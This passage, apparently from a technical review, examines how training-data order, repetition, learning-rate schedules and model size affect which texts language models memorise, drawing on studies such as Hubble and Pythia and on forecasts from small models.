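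"Early" here refers to when a checkpoint first reproduced a passage, which can be far from when the model saw it. Leybzon could not find the order of OLMo's training data, so the thesis does not establish when the model saw each passage. The first checkpoint after the start had processed about 0.9% of the training tokens, which would include roughly 11,000 of the sampled passages if they were spread evenly, and it already reproduced 3,096. The model is very unlikely to have memorised more than a quarter of the passages it had seen in the first 5,000 steps after seeing each only once. More probably, many of the 3,096 were common or formulaic passages that it could complete without having seen the particular document. Leybzon found that the passages extractable for most of training tended to follow templates, such as directory entries that repeat a business's name, address and phone number.

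The advice about the end of training has a different weakness, which is how the passages were selected. Among passages that the finished model could reproduce, the number extractable jumped by 4,177 between the second-last checkpoint and the last. But selecting passages that are extractable at one checkpoint guarantees a peak there, because some are extractable only briefly. When Leybzon selected passages by the checkpoint three-quarters of the way through training, the same kind of peak appeared there. Leybzon notes that the jump does not show that the last checkpoint is special.

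Leybzon repeated the analysis on the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model and found similar results. Pythia's learning rate follows the usual schedule of warm-up and decline, but Leybzon thought it was constant and so took the results as a sign that the learning rate was not responsible. Leybzon acknowledges that only randomised experiments could confirm the thesis's advice. The thesis does measure well how often passages become extractable or stop being so. Of the 24,687 passages that the three-quarters checkpoint could reproduce, 18% failed at the next checkpoint, and nearly all of those became extractable again later.

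### Recency in a model's activations

A model may also hold information about when it learned something, even if it doesn't reproduce any text. In *Fresh in Memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) looked for this information in activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes a prompt. They fine-tuned the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model on six datasets, one after another. Each contained questions and answers about famous people, with their names replaced by random strings so that the model could not use what it already knew about them.

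They then asked the model a new kind of question about each invented name and averaged the activations for each dataset. In a suitable two-dimensional projection, the six averages lay along a straight line in training order. A probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations, could distinguish names in the first dataset from names in the last with over 90% accuracy, even for names the probe had not been trained on. When the researchers trained the model on an earlier dataset again, that dataset's average moved to the most recent end of the line. Thirty more passes of training on all six datasets mixed together reduced the probe's accuracy to about 63%, still above the 50% expected from guessing.

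The signal for individual training examples was much weaker. In a separate experiment, every name appeared in both training stages, but with different questions in each. The probe correctly identified a question's training stage only about 60% of the time, and this signal disappeared after mixed training.

This preprint is strong evidence that a model can encode the order of distinct blocks of fine-tuning data, but only weak evidence about ordinary training. A shuffled run has no such blocks, and a typical passage is not repeated five times in a row, as most of the fine-tuning data was. The effect did not depend on repetition, though, because it also appeared when the model was trained just once on each of many different sentences about a name. Krasheninnikov and colleagues leave open whether it would arise in a model trained from scratch. They also do not measure whether the model retains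 the wording of recent text better than that of older text.

### What a different shuffle changes overall

If order affects the probability of individual passages, a new shuffle might also change how good a model is. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) trained Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with nine new random seeds per size, making ten models of each size with the original runs. The seed sets both the data order and the parameters' random starting values.

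Models of the same size trained with different seeds generally had similar accuracy on multiple-choice tests, except for two runs at 410 million parameters in which the loss suddenly spiked during training.

The individual answers varied much more. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement between seeds with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

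Kappa peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there. On questions with four equally popular options, where chance agreement is 25%, a kappa of 0.5 means two models choose the same answer 62.5% of the time. Two models with the same score can therefore disagree on more than a third of the questions.

These runs cannot show how much of the disagreement comes from data order, because the starting parameters changed too. Kuditipudi and colleagues come closer to isolating order by using three published versions of an OLMo 2 model trained on the same final 50 billion tokens in different orders. They took 640 tokens of text generated by one version and compared the text's probability under that version with its probability under the other two. The median p-value was 0.006 for models with 1 billion parameters and 0.001 for models with 7 billion. The results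 varied widely because each test had only two models for comparison. Still, they suggest that reshuffling about 1% of training detectably changes the text a model writes.

Van der Wal and colleagues' results show that an average can stay stable despite many changes in individual cases. The same could be true of the total amount of text a model memorises, although they did not measure memorisation.

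### Average probability and exact reproduction

The order effects these tests detect are compatible with the even spread of extractable text that Biderman and colleagues reported. A small shift in average probability need not change which few passages a model can reproduce exactly. In the invented difference-in-differences example, memorisation raised the log-probability of a 2,048-token sequence by 30. Divided equally among the tokens, that increase makes each correct token about 1.5% more probable. In the ferry sentence, the correct word "second" had a probability of 0.4 and a rival had 0.5. A 1.5% rise takes "second" to 0.406, so the model still outputs the rival and the sentence fails the exact test.

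A shift of this size matters only for borderline passages, where the correct token and another are almost equally probable. Leybzon's results suggest that many of the passages a model can reproduce are borderline, since 18% of reproducible passages dropped out between two checkpoints. A recency effect on average probability should therefore increase extractable text towards the end of training, but perhaps only slightly, and the Poisson comparison could easily have missed it.

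The gain in probability may also be uneven. If most of it falls on passages that are far from extractable, the average rises but the exact count stays the same, whereas a gain concentrated on a few nearly memorised passages could raise the count sharply with little change in the average. The OLMo 2 study found another reason the two measures can diverge. Developers sometimes average the parameters of several versions of a model. The losses of these averaged models suggested less overfitting, but the models often reproduced more training text than any of the original versions.

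No study appears to have tested this explanation directly, by comparing both average probability and exact reproduction across positions in a single shuffled run. The closest is another experiment by Kuditipudi and colleagues, who generated text from checkpoints of the deduplicated 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model. They looked for matches of up to eight tokens with text from the first 100,000 training steps, and tested whether later batches had more matches. Text generated at step 100,000 did match later batches more, but it took 19.2 million generated tokens to reach a median p-value of 0.0003. With the same amount of text generated at the end of training, the median was 0.29, so the trend was no longer detectable.

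This is consistent with order affecting exact wording much less than average probability. But many eight-token matches are stock phrases that a model could produce without having memorised any particular passage, and random sampling adds noise. A better test would count how many 32-token continuations the finished model reproduces from each position in the training order. This would require no new training for the Pythia models, because their lists of memorised sequences and the order of their training data are already public.

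## Experiments that change when a text is seen

Shuffling scatters the copies of a text across training, so studies of shuffled runs provide little evidence about text that a model sees in only one period. If a text has 16 copies, the chance that all of them land in the same quarter of training is about one in a billion. Researchers who control the training data can deliberately place all the copies in one quarter, as Wei and colleagues did for *Hubble*, published in October 2025.

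### The Hubble models

The Hubble models follow the design of Meta's Llama 3, with small changes, and come in pairs. One model in each pair was trained on ordinary web pages, and the other on the same pages with extra texts inserted. There are four pairs, one for each combination of size (1 or 8 billion parameters) and amount of data (100 or 500 billion tokens). The first model in each pair shows how well the second would have predicted the extra texts without training on them, which is the baseline needed to measure counterfactual memorisation.

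The extra texts imitate material that causes problems when a model memorises it. To study copyright, Wei and colleagues used 1,000-character passages from old books and recent Wikipedia articles, and one sentence from each of many paraphrase pairs. To study privacy, they used invented biographies, the openings of human-rights cases, and chats. They also inserted questions and answers from standard tests, such as MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects.

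The number of copies of each text was chosen at random from 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256. The copies totalled 79.9 million tokens, or 0.08% of the smaller training set, and did not harm the models' general abilities.

Random assignment is useful only if the copy counts are right, so the researchers searched the web pages for text that matched the insertions and removed 7,540 documents. They also dropped very short insertions that already occurred in the web pages. The Pythia studies had no such protection against hidden copies. The precautions failed for one language test because many of its questions shared an opening sentence. Models answered more than half of the questions they had never trained on because they had trained on similar ones, so the researchers discounted that test.

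### One quarter of training at a time

For the timing experiment, Wei and colleagues trained six more models with 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, or about 48,000 steps. Two received the extra texts only in the first or second half of training, and each of the other four received them in a single quarter.

The finished model had not memorised texts that appeared only in the first quarter of training. When the texts appeared only in the last quarter, it memorised more than a model trained on them throughout. On memorisation tests covering copyright, privacy and test questions, models trained on the texts early scored lower than those trained on them late.

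The first-quarter result is striking because some texts had as many as 256 copies. Models memorise a text very strongly when that many copies are spread over training. Even in the 1-billion-parameter model trained on five times as much data, such texts were almost perfectly distinguishable from unseen ones. The number of copies is therefore a poor guide to memorisation unless the model keeps seeing them as training continues.

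The four single-quarter runs can be compared most directly with each other, because they differ only in when the texts appeared and in the learning rate at that time. Comparing them with the model that received the texts throughout training also introduces a difference in spacing. With the same number of copies, a text with 256 copies appears about every 47 steps in a single-quarter run, instead of every 188. This closer spacing may account for some of the extra memorisation in the last-quarter run.

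The experiment used one model size and one training run per arrangement. Limited computing time is a likely reason, since the six runs took about 6,800 processor hours and a single run of the 8-billion-parameter model took 7,600. Larger models may well retain early text for longer, because Tirumala and colleagues found that they tend to forget less.

### The same copies in more data

Across the four original pairs, the number of copies stays fixed while the rest of the data grows. In the 8-billion-parameter models, memorisation on nearly every task rose more slowly with the number of copies when they trained on 500 billion tokens than when they trained on 100 billion. Wei and colleagues call this dilution and recommend training on more data as one way to reduce memorisation of sensitive text.

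The results for membership inference, the guessing test that Morris and colleagues also used, show how copies, model size and type of text interact. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen inserted text has a lower loss than a randomly chosen text with no copies, so 0.5 means pure guessing. These models trained on 500 billion tokens:

| Text | Parameters | 1 copy | 4 copies | 16 copies | 64 copies | 256 copies |
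|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passages from little-read books | 1 billion | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Passages from little-read books | 8 billion | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Invented biographies | 1 billion | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Invented biographies | 8 billion | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| MMLU questions | 1 billion | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
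| MMLU questions | 8 billion | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The larger model needs 16 copies of a book passage to reach the score that the smaller one reaches with 64. Biographies stand out after fewer copies than book passages do, perhaps because they contain random details, such as identification numbers, that a model cannot guess.

The scores for a single copy are close to chance. The 8-billion-parameter model that never trained on the inserted texts should score 0.5 every time, but its scores ranged from 0.46 to 0.55, so a score of 0.54 could be noise.

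In the models trained on 100 billion tokens, however, a single copy of a question was enough to raise accuracy on three of the standard tests. Personal details needed more copies. After 16 copies, the 8-billion-parameter model could supply a missing fact with nearly 100% accuracy if the prompt contained the rest of the biography, but accuracy was considerably lower if the prompt contained only the person's name. Chats were harder still. Even after 64 copies, the best test identified the right username from ten candidates only 34% of the time when given a description of the person's interests.

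Dilution works only if the number of copies does not grow with the data. A developer who collects five times as many web pages may also collect five times as many copies of the same leaked password. The recommendation therefore depends on deduplication, and Wei and colleagues present the two measures as complementary.

### Rise and decay

Wei and colleagues also tested checkpoints taken every 2,000 steps in the timing runs, using Wikipedia passages and paraphrased sentences with 256 copies. In each run, memorisation rose while the copies were appearing, peaked once the model had seen them all, and then decayed.

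A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how the same process could produce both the timing results and dilution. Suppose that each exposure adds one unit of memory, and that a share f of the total fades before the next exposure. The level just after an exposure then settles where the gain equals the loss:

level = 1/f

If each exposure adds one unit of memory and a tenth of the total fades before the next, the level settles at 10 units. With five times as much other data, the copies are five times as far apart, so 41% (1 − 0.9⁵) fades between them and the level settles at only 2.4 units. If the copies are instead squeezed into a quarter of the original run, only 2.6% fades between them and the level reaches about 38 units. After the last exposure, nothing replaces the loss. If a tenth fades every 188 steps, 90% of the memory would be gone after about 4,100 steps.

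Lesci and colleagues found that forgetting levelled off after about 25,000 steps, and in the experiments of Tirumala and colleagues, accuracy on a briefly seen batch fell to a floor above zero. Assuming a constant rate of loss therefore overstates how much is eventually forgotten. The Hubble checkpoints are also too far apart to show the effect of a single exposure, so the published curves show the accumulated level of memorisation. In a quarter-length run, a text with 256 copies appears about 43 times between two checkpoints.

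### The learning rate after the last exposure

The number of remaining steps is a crude measure of how much later training can overwrite a memory. If the learning rate were zero, even a million more steps would not change the parameters. The sum of the learning rates over the remaining steps should be a better measure, because each step moves the parameters in proportion to its learning rate.

The two measures differ considerably for the Hubble timing runs. The learning rate rose to 0.0004 over the first 5% of steps, then fell along a cosine curve to a tenth of its peak. The shares in this table are calculated from that schedule, assuming the initial rise was linear.

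| Texts inserted in | Share of the summed learning rate in that quarter | Steps still to come | Summed learning rate still to come |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 40% | 75% | 60% |
| Second quarter | 35% | 50% | 25% |
| Third quarter | 19% | 25% | 7% |
| Last quarter | 7% | 0% | 0% |

The last quarter accounts for only 7% of the summed learning rate, so training adjusted the model much less towards its texts than towards those in the first quarter. The finished model still retained the last quarter's texts best. In these runs, the absence of later training mattered more than the strength of the original updates.

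If forgetting depended on the number of steps, showing a text one quarter earlier would always add the same amount of forgetting. If it depends on the summed learning rate, the first and second quarters should differ most, and the model should remember text from the third quarter almost as well as text from the last. The schedule also changes how strongly the model initially learns each text, which complicates the prediction.

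The timing runs cannot show whether the learning rate affects what a model retains, because all six followed the same learning-rate schedule. A better experiment would insert the same texts at the same steps in two runs, one with a constant learning rate and one with a falling rate. If the texts were inserted before the two rates diverged, any difference in what the finished models retained would have to come from the later learning rate.

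This also affects how to interpret the strong recency bias in the OLMo 2 study, where text from the cooldown was especially easy to extract. A falling learning rate protects text seen just before or during the fall from being forgotten. The same text might have affected the finished model differently if it had been shown equally late in a run that ended at a high learning rate.

### A search index inside a language model

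Most of the evidence on forgetting comes from researchers who worry that a model will remember too much, but the search company Octen needs its model to remember. *Octen-WebGR* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model meant to memorise the addresses of 201 million web pages. If someone types "nyt connections", the model should output a two-token code for the page of that *New York Times* puzzle. It learned from 1.13 billion pairs, each made up of a search query and a page that people clicked on.

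In experiments with up to 32 million addresses, the model's retention of a pair depended on how often and how late in training it had seen that pair, not on how many other pairs it had to hold. Xu and colleagues conclude that the training schedule matters as much as the size of the model.

The capacity figures from random data make this plausible. Picking out one of 32 million pages takes about 25 bits, so storing one query for each page would take 0.8 billion bits. At 3.6 bits per parameter, even the smaller of Octen's two released models, which has 0.6 billion parameters, can hold about 2.2 billion bits. A model can therefore forget a pair that training never repeats, even when it has plenty of capacity.

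The sampling of the training data accounts for this. A query with 100 times as many clicks as another appears only about 10 times as often, which leaves more room for unpopular queries. When a query is clearly aimed at one page, that page is also guaranteed a minimum number of appearances. The model was still weakest on rarely clicked pages, and a conventional search method did better on them.

This is a company's report on its own product, the model was fine-tuned from an existing one, and two-token codes are very different from passages of prose. Still, the result is consistent with *Hubble*'s finding that continued exposure is important, and it comes from developers who had a strong incentive to make the memories last.

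### Memories that come back

A model that fails the exact test on a passage may still have it memorised. Researchers have found passages that a model reproduces at one checkpoint, fails to reproduce at a later one, and then reproduces again without any further exposure. They call these latent memories and argue that the passages stayed encoded in the parameters. The model had apparently seen many of them only once.

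The exact test could produce much of this pattern. If unrelated training raised the probability of "second" in the ferry sentence from 0.4 to 0.46 and lowered that of its rival from 0.5 to 0.44, the model would suddenly reproduce the whole sentence. Another small change could make it fail again. The model would have remembered the sentence well throughout, and only the test result would have changed. Leybzon saw this kind of switching back and forth between OLMo's checkpoints.

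The claim that the model saw a passage only once needs more caution, because Huang, Yang and Potts found close variants of sequences that seemed rare. The model could start reproducing a passage again because it had trained on something similar in the meantime, even if the exact words never recurred.

Latent memories make the first-quarter result in *Hubble* a little less reassuring. Wei and colleagues describe their tests as lower bounds on what the models remember. They also measured the probability the models gave the Wikipedia passages, which would not fluctuate in the same way, and it too fell after the models saw the last copy. So a strong hidden memory of those passages is unlikely, but a faint trace is much more likely, since the order in which a model saw its training data remains statistically detectable long afterwards.

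### How a single update affects a passage

Eichin and colleagues looked for the cause of forgetting in individual updates to the Pythia models. An update changes every parameter slightly, so it has a size and a direction. Its effect on a passage is the product of three quantities:

change in loss = −(sensitivity × size of the update × alignment)

Sensitivity is how much the passage's loss changes when the parameters change. Alignment is the cosine of the angle between the update and the direction that would lower the passage's loss fastest. It is 1 if the two directions are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. An update at right angles to the direction of fastest decrease can change the model greatly but barely affect the passage's loss.

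Every update is a sum of contributions, one from each sequence in the batch and others from the training method, such as weight decay, which pulls all parameters slightly towards zero. The formula applies to each contribution separately, so it can separate the effect of a passage's own appearance in the batch from that of everything else.

Suppose, with mostly invented numbers, that a common passage has a sensitivity of 2. When it appears in training, it contributes an update of size 0.01 with an alignment of 0.35, which lowers its loss by 0.007. Each later update has a size of 0.05 and an alignment of −0.001, which raises the loss by 0.0001. After 70 such updates the gain is gone, and the passage must appear again to restore it. If a rare passage had an alignment of exactly zero with later updates, its gain would last indefinitely.

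The alignment of 0.35 is realistic. For most of the 1-billion-parameter model's training, the alignment between a passage and its own contribution was 0.3 to 0.4 for memorised passages with more than five copies, about 0.25 for memorised passages with five copies or fewer, and 0.18 for passages the finished model could not reproduce. Memorised passages therefore gain more from each appearance, relative to the size of the update.

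The common passages also lose more between appearances. They had the highest sensitivity, and both weight decay and updates from other data worked against them. Alignment may therefore explain why common passages must keep reappearing to stay memorised, while rare memorised ones need not. The rare ones had an average alignment with other data of around zero, so the rest of training barely disturbs the directions they occupy.

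The first half of this explanation fits well with *Hubble*, where memorisation of texts with up to 256 copies faded once the copies stopped. The second half is harder to assess, because passages that the model never memorised also had an average alignment of around zero with other data. A lack of disturbance therefore cannot be enough for a passage to be memorised. The difference must lie partly in how much the model gains from seeing the passage.

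Eichin and colleagues chose passages that the finished model could reproduce, so their sample of rare memorised passages excluded any that later training had erased. The low disturbance they measured may therefore apply only to rare passages that survived later training, not to rare text in general. An average effect of zero can also occur when other data help some passages and damage others.

The samples were small, with 32 passages in each of four groups: common or rare, memorised or not. The researchers removed code and simple repetitions, which account for much of what the Pythia models reproduce. They also had to estimate part of each update, because the published checkpoints lack some values the training software used.

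### Early signs of memorisation

The same measurements can help predict which passages a model will memorise. On average, the loss on memorised passages separated from the loss on other text after 256 of the 143,000 training steps for common passages and after 1,000 for rare ones. Eichin and colleagues used the 128 passages to train and test a linear classifier that tells memorised passages from the rest, testing it each time on passages it had not trained on. The classifier did better when it used alignment, sensitivity and update size as well as the loss, especially early in training and in the larger models.

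Half of the 128 passages were memorised, which makes the task much easier than searching real training data. Suppose a classifier is right 90% of the time about both memorised and other passages, and only 1% of the passages in a dataset are memorised. Only about 8% of the passages it flags would be memorised. The result is better evidence that memorisation leaves early signs than that a developer could use those signs to find individual memorised passages.

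Eichin and colleagues also tested their explanation by changing parameters in the finished model. They chose a small set, mostly in the lower layers, that had been influential early in training. After the change, the model no longer reproduced the memorised passages. This suggests that measurements made early in training identify parameters that the memories still depend on much later.

### Two reasons for placing sensitive text early

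*Pythia* (Biderman and colleagues) and *Hubble* (Wei and colleagues) both advise developers to place sensitive text early in training. *Pythia* recommends this because it gives developers time to test for memorisation and stop the run, whereas *Hubble* recommends it because the model is likely to forget the text.

These reasons lead to different decisions. If a test shortly after the first quarter of training finds that the model has memorised the text, a developer following *Pythia* would consider stopping. *Hubble* suggests that this is the worst time to judge, because memorisation is near its peak and may have disappeared by the end. Testing just after the model sees the last copy and again when training ends would be more informative. The first test still matters for a developer who publishes intermediate checkpoints, since those checkpoints may have memorised text that the finished model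 has not retained.

*Hubble* has the stronger evidence, since its researchers moved the texts to different points in training and measured the result. Its advice still depends on the text not coming back in another form. In a separate run, Wei and colleagues replaced the exact copies of each biography with paraphrases. The 8-billion-parameter model chose the right missing fact 89% of the time when given the rest of the biography, compared with 100% after exact copies. When given only the name, it did better than the model trained on exact copies. Paraphrases of MMLU questions, however, did not help the model answer the originals. So later paraphrases could probably renew a model's memory of a personal fact, even if its memory of the original wording faded.

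A more basic objection to early placement is that a developer who can find a sensitive text and move it can usually delete it. Early placement makes sense only for text that is worth training on despite the risk, such as medical records that teach a model how doctors write. The hope is that the model will keep the general lessons and forget the names and wording. The timing runs tested only the forgetting, because they measured what the models remembered of the texts and not what else they had learned from them.

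Removing a memory after training is not yet a good alternative to placing sensitive texts early in training. On their largest model, Wei and colleagues tried three methods of unlearning, which is further training meant to erase chosen texts. All three also damaged the model's memory of similar texts that it was supposed to keep. Early placement avoids this problem if the developer knows in advance which texts are sensitive.

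### When order should matter

Order should matter least for repeated text in shuffled data. If n copies of a text fall at random points in training, the average share of training that follows the last copy is

1/(n + 1)

In a run of 48,000 steps, this gives:

| Copies | Average share of training after the last copy | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 24,000 |
| 4 | 20% | 9,600 |
| 16 | 6% | 2,800 |
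| 64 | 1.5% | 740 |
| 256 | 0.4% | 190 |

A text with 256 copies has nearly always appeared recently, which is how repetition could hide an effect of order in the Pythia experiment.

A text with only one copy in the training data can appear at any point in training, so its position varies much more than that of a text with many copies. But the model can rarely reproduce a single-copy text, wherever it appears.

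The large effects should appear when a text has enough copies to be memorised and all of them fall in one period. Shuffling almost never groups the copies this way, but training in stages does. Developers may drop a source halfway through, add a new one for the final stage, or fine-tune the model on a small collection of documents. How much of the text the model retains then depends on the training that follows. A long stretch at a high learning rate should erase most of it, as in the first-quarter run of *Hubble*. The finished model is likely to retain a text seen in the cooldown, because little training follows and the learning rate is close to its lowest.

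## Forecasting which text a large model will memorise

A developer normally finds out what a model has memorised only after paying to train it. Small test runs can give some earlier warning, but how much depends on what the developer wants to predict. The total amount a large model will memorise follows a fairly regular trend, and so does the average strength with which it memorises a group of texts. It is much harder to forecast whether the model will memorise a single passage, which is what matters to someone worried about a particular contract or medical record.

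### Small models as a warning

In *Emergent and Predictable Memorization*, Biderman and colleagues imagine an engineer who is about to train a model with billions of parameters on data that include a small amount of sensitive text. The engineer cannot delete all of that text, because filters for personal information miss some of it, and copyrighted books may be worth training on even if the model should not recite them. The engineer controls the order of the data, can save checkpoints and can run some tests that use little compute before the full run.

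The study forecasts which passages a large model will memorise by testing a model that took less compute to train, either a small model trained in full or an early checkpoint of the large one. If that model reproduces a passage exactly, the forecast is that the large model will too. Otherwise, the forecast is that it won't.

Precision is the share of flagged passages that the large model goes on to memorise. Recall is the share of the large model's memorised passages that the forecast flagged. A false alarm makes the engineer discard a cheap test run that could have gone ahead. A miss wastes a full training run and produces a model that may leak the text. Biderman and colleagues therefore care mainly about recall and would accept low precision to improve it.

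The results were the reverse, with precision higher than recall. The 70-million-parameter Pythia model predicted which text the 12-billion-parameter model would memorise with a precision of 0.956 and a recall of 0.197. The 6.9-billion-parameter model, which is more than half the size of the 12-billion-parameter model, had a precision of 0.884 and a recall of 0.795.

Suppose the engineer has 10,000 sensitive passages that are as easy to memorise as the rest of the data. The 12-billion-parameter model memorised 1.62% of its training sequences, so it would memorise about 162 of the passages. A forecast based on the 70-million-parameter model would flag 33 passages, 32 of them correctly, and miss 130. A forecast based on the 6.9-billion-parameter model would flag 146, 129 of them correctly, and miss 33.

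If the 70-million-parameter model reproduces a passage, the large model will therefore almost certainly memorise it too. If the small model fails to reproduce a passage, the large model is only slightly less likely than average to memorise it. It memorises 1.3% of these passages, compared with 1.62% of all passages. It memorises 0.3% of the passages that the 6.9-billion-parameter model fails to reproduce.

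The pattern held when the researchers required twice as many matching tokens and when they used the deduplicated Pythia models. The smallest model's recall fell to 0.140 in the first check and was 0.218 in the second. Both checks used a single model family and tested only the opening of each training sequence.

### Why small models miss so much

Precision and recall have the same numerator, the number of passages that both models memorised. Dividing one by the other cancels it:

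recall / precision = passages the small model memorised / passages the large model memorised

For the 70-million-parameter model this gives 0.197 / 0.956, or 0.21. It memorised about a fifth as many passages as the large model, so recall could not have exceeded 0.21 even if the large model had memorised all of them too. The misses therefore occur both because the small model memorises fewer passages and because the large model did not memorise some of those. This table, calculated from the published figures, gives the misses as shares of what the 12-billion-parameter model memorised.

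| Small model (parameters) | Recall | Highest possible recall | Missed because it memorises less | Missed because it memorises other text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 0.197 | 0.21 | 79% | 1% |
| 410 million | 0.401 | 0.43 | 57% | 3% |
| 1 billion | 0.512 | 0.55 | 45% | 4% |
| 2.8 billion | 0.658 | 0.72 | 28% | 7% |
| 6.9 billion | 0.795 | 0.90 | 10% | 10% |

The largest model memorises almost all the text that the smallest one does. Biderman and colleagues nevertheless conclude that small models are very poor predictors of what a large model will memorise, and they are right for an engineer who relies on the exact test. The forecast fails mainly because that test flags too few passages, and a more sensitive test might flag more.

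Half of the misses at 6.9 billion parameters occur because the model memorises other text, and some of that may be chance. Eichin and colleagues found that some of the published labels are unreliable. A second 12-billion-parameter model, trained on the same text in a different order, would probably also memorise some different passages from the first. The overlap between what two such models memorise would be a fairer standard for a forecast than a recall of 1.

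Rare text is the hardest to forecast. In the counts by Prashanth and colleagues, recollection made up 4.5% of what the smallest deduplicated model memorised and 11.3% of what the largest did. The smallest model also memorised only 0.23 times as many passages in all. For recollected text, its recall therefore cannot exceed

0.23 × 4.5 / 11.3 = 0.09

A recall of about 0.2 for all text therefore overstates how well a small model predicts memorisation of the text that matters most for privacy. Much of what a small model flags is widely copied text, which an engineer could find by searching the data for duplicates.

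### Totals and averages

Given the largest model's memorisation rate of 1.62%, the same ratios give rates of 0.33% at 70 million parameters, 0.89% at 1 billion and 1.46% at 6.9 billion. A forecaster with only the five models of up to 1.4 billion parameters could have fitted a curve to their rates and extended it to the largest model's 12 billion. A straight line against the logarithm of size predicts 1.42%, which is 12% too low. A power law, in which each tenfold increase in size multiplies the rate by a constant, predicts 2.14%, which is 32% too high.

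Forecasts from the five small models come within about a third of the total number of passages that the 12-billion-parameter model memorises, although that model is more than eight times larger than any of them. The largest of the five, used on its own to identify individual passages, misses 45% of those that the 12-billion-parameter model memorises. The choice of curve matters more as the gap in size grows, and the results from the five small models don't show which curve to prefer.

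These totals also weaken the case for the maximum capacity that Chen and colleagues inferred in 2024 from the smaller rise above 2.8 billion parameters. Size increases 40-fold from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, but only about fourfold from 2.8 to 12 billion. Per tenfold increase in size, the rates from Biderman and colleagues rise faster above 2.8 billion. In the later comparison by Chen, Han and Miyao, the Pythia counts flattened above 1 billion parameters. That comparison drew equal samples from every domain, whereas the forecasting study covered the whole dataset in its natural proportions. A forecast of the total therefore applies only to the mix of text it was based on.

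Averages over groups of texts are also fairly predictable. Lesci and colleagues found that trends were stable enough across Pythia sizes to forecast larger models from smaller ones. Morris and colleagues derived a formula from tiny models, and its predictions were close to the membership-inference scores of a 1.56-billion-parameter model. A developer can use such forecasts to decide how thoroughly to deduplicate a dataset, but not to identify which of 10,000 passages will be among the 162.

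### What a better forecast costs

Biderman and colleagues estimate the computation needed for training as

operations = 6 × parameters × tokens

All Pythia models trained on the same number of tokens, so the compute needed for a full training run is proportional to model size. The 70-million-parameter model takes 0.6% as much compute as the 12-billion-parameter one, the 1-billion-parameter model 8%, and the 6.9-billion-parameter model 58%. Testing a small set of sensitive passages adds little to this, but testing all the training text adds substantially more, since running a text through a model takes about a third as much compute as training on it.

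The alternative is to start training the large model and test it early. The first checkpoint in the study, taken after 16% of the full training compute, had a recall of only 0.500.

In the draft of April 2023, Biderman and colleagues had swapped the precision and recall of the checkpoints, so the first one appeared to have a recall of 0.918 and a precision of 0.500. With recall that high, an early checkpoint would miss few of the passages that the finished model memorises, and they told engineers they could rely on it. They also gave 0.078% as the share of passages that the finished model had memorised but the first checkpoint had not. The corrected recall implies about 0.8%, ten times as many. *Position*, a 2026 paper with the same first author, still repeats the draft's conclusion that checkpoints predict better than smaller, fully trained models.

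At similar cost, the published figures point the other way:

| Fully trained model | Share of full cost | Recall | 12-billion-parameter checkpoint | Share of full cost | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion | 12% | 0.554 | 23 million sequences | 16% | 0.500 |
| 2.8 billion | 23% | 0.658 | 44 million sequences | 30% | 0.575 |
| 6.9 billion | 58% | 0.795 | 85 million sequences | 58% | 0.711 |

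The smaller model does better in every row, although the comparison is not exact because the checkpoint figures cover only the first 23 million sequences. A checkpoint has one practical advantage, since an engineer who finds no problem can continue the same run.

Biderman and colleagues also plotted recall against compute for partly trained models of every size. Below about 1% of the compute used for the full training run, larger models were better predictors than smaller ones given the same compute. Between about 1% and 10%, size made no difference. Above about 10%, the best predictor was the smallest model that could use all the available compute. Such plots usually give straight lines on logarithmic axes, but these did not. The researchers found the precision curves even stranger, with the 12-billion-parameter checkpoints behaving quite unlike the rest.

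Both oddities have fairly simple explanations, though neither appears in the study. Recall equals precision multiplied by the ratio of passages the predictor has memorised to passages the predicted model has memorised. Precision only varies between 0.88 and 0.96 in the published tables, so recall mostly reflects how much each predictor has memorised. The 12-billion-parameter checkpoints are the only predictors that become the model they are predicting, so their precision must reach 1 at the end of training. Nothing requires this of a smaller model's precision.

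For budgets above about 1% of the full run, the study recommends using the smallest model that can use the full budget without training on more tokens than the final run will, and placing the sensitive text at the start of that model's data. The placement advice assumes that order makes no difference, but Kuditipudi and colleagues found that models are more likely to memorise text they see later. If the final run will spread the sensitive text throughout training, a test run that includes it only at the start could, for that reason alone, miss passages the final model will memorise. The test run should therefore place the text as the final run will.

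### Emergent memorisation

Biderman and colleagues use the term "emergent memorisation" for text that a large model memorises even though the memorisation of smaller models did not predict it. They borrow "emergent" from research on abilities that appear suddenly as models grow. They accept that the analogy is imperfect, and call what they saw "emergent" or "semi-emergent".

The total amount of memorised text rises steadily across all eight model sizes, which gives little support for calling the change sudden. The result for a single passage does change abruptly, but exact-match scoring counts a passage as either memorised or not, so any change in it must be abrupt.

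How much memorisation counts as emergent also depends on which smaller model is used for comparison. Someone who had tested only the 70-million-parameter model would have failed to predict about 80% of what the 12-billion-parameter model memorised. With the 6.9-billion-parameter model, they would have missed about 20%. The study based its predictions only on whether the smaller model had memorised a text, which proved a poor predictor. The smaller models' probabilities might have predicted more of it. Biderman and colleagues call for further study in models above 12 billion parameters, where the gap between a test run and the full-scale run is usually larger.

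### Scores in place of labels

A continuous score would remove the limit on recall, because the engineer could flag as many passages as seemed prudent. Suppose a miss costs c times as much as a false alarm. The engineer should then flag every passage that the large model will memorise with a probability above

1 / (1 + c)

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for flagging a passage is a 10% chance that the large model will memorise it. The exact test on a small model can't be adjusted this way, because it flags passages that the large model is over 90% likely to memorise and puts everything else in one group.

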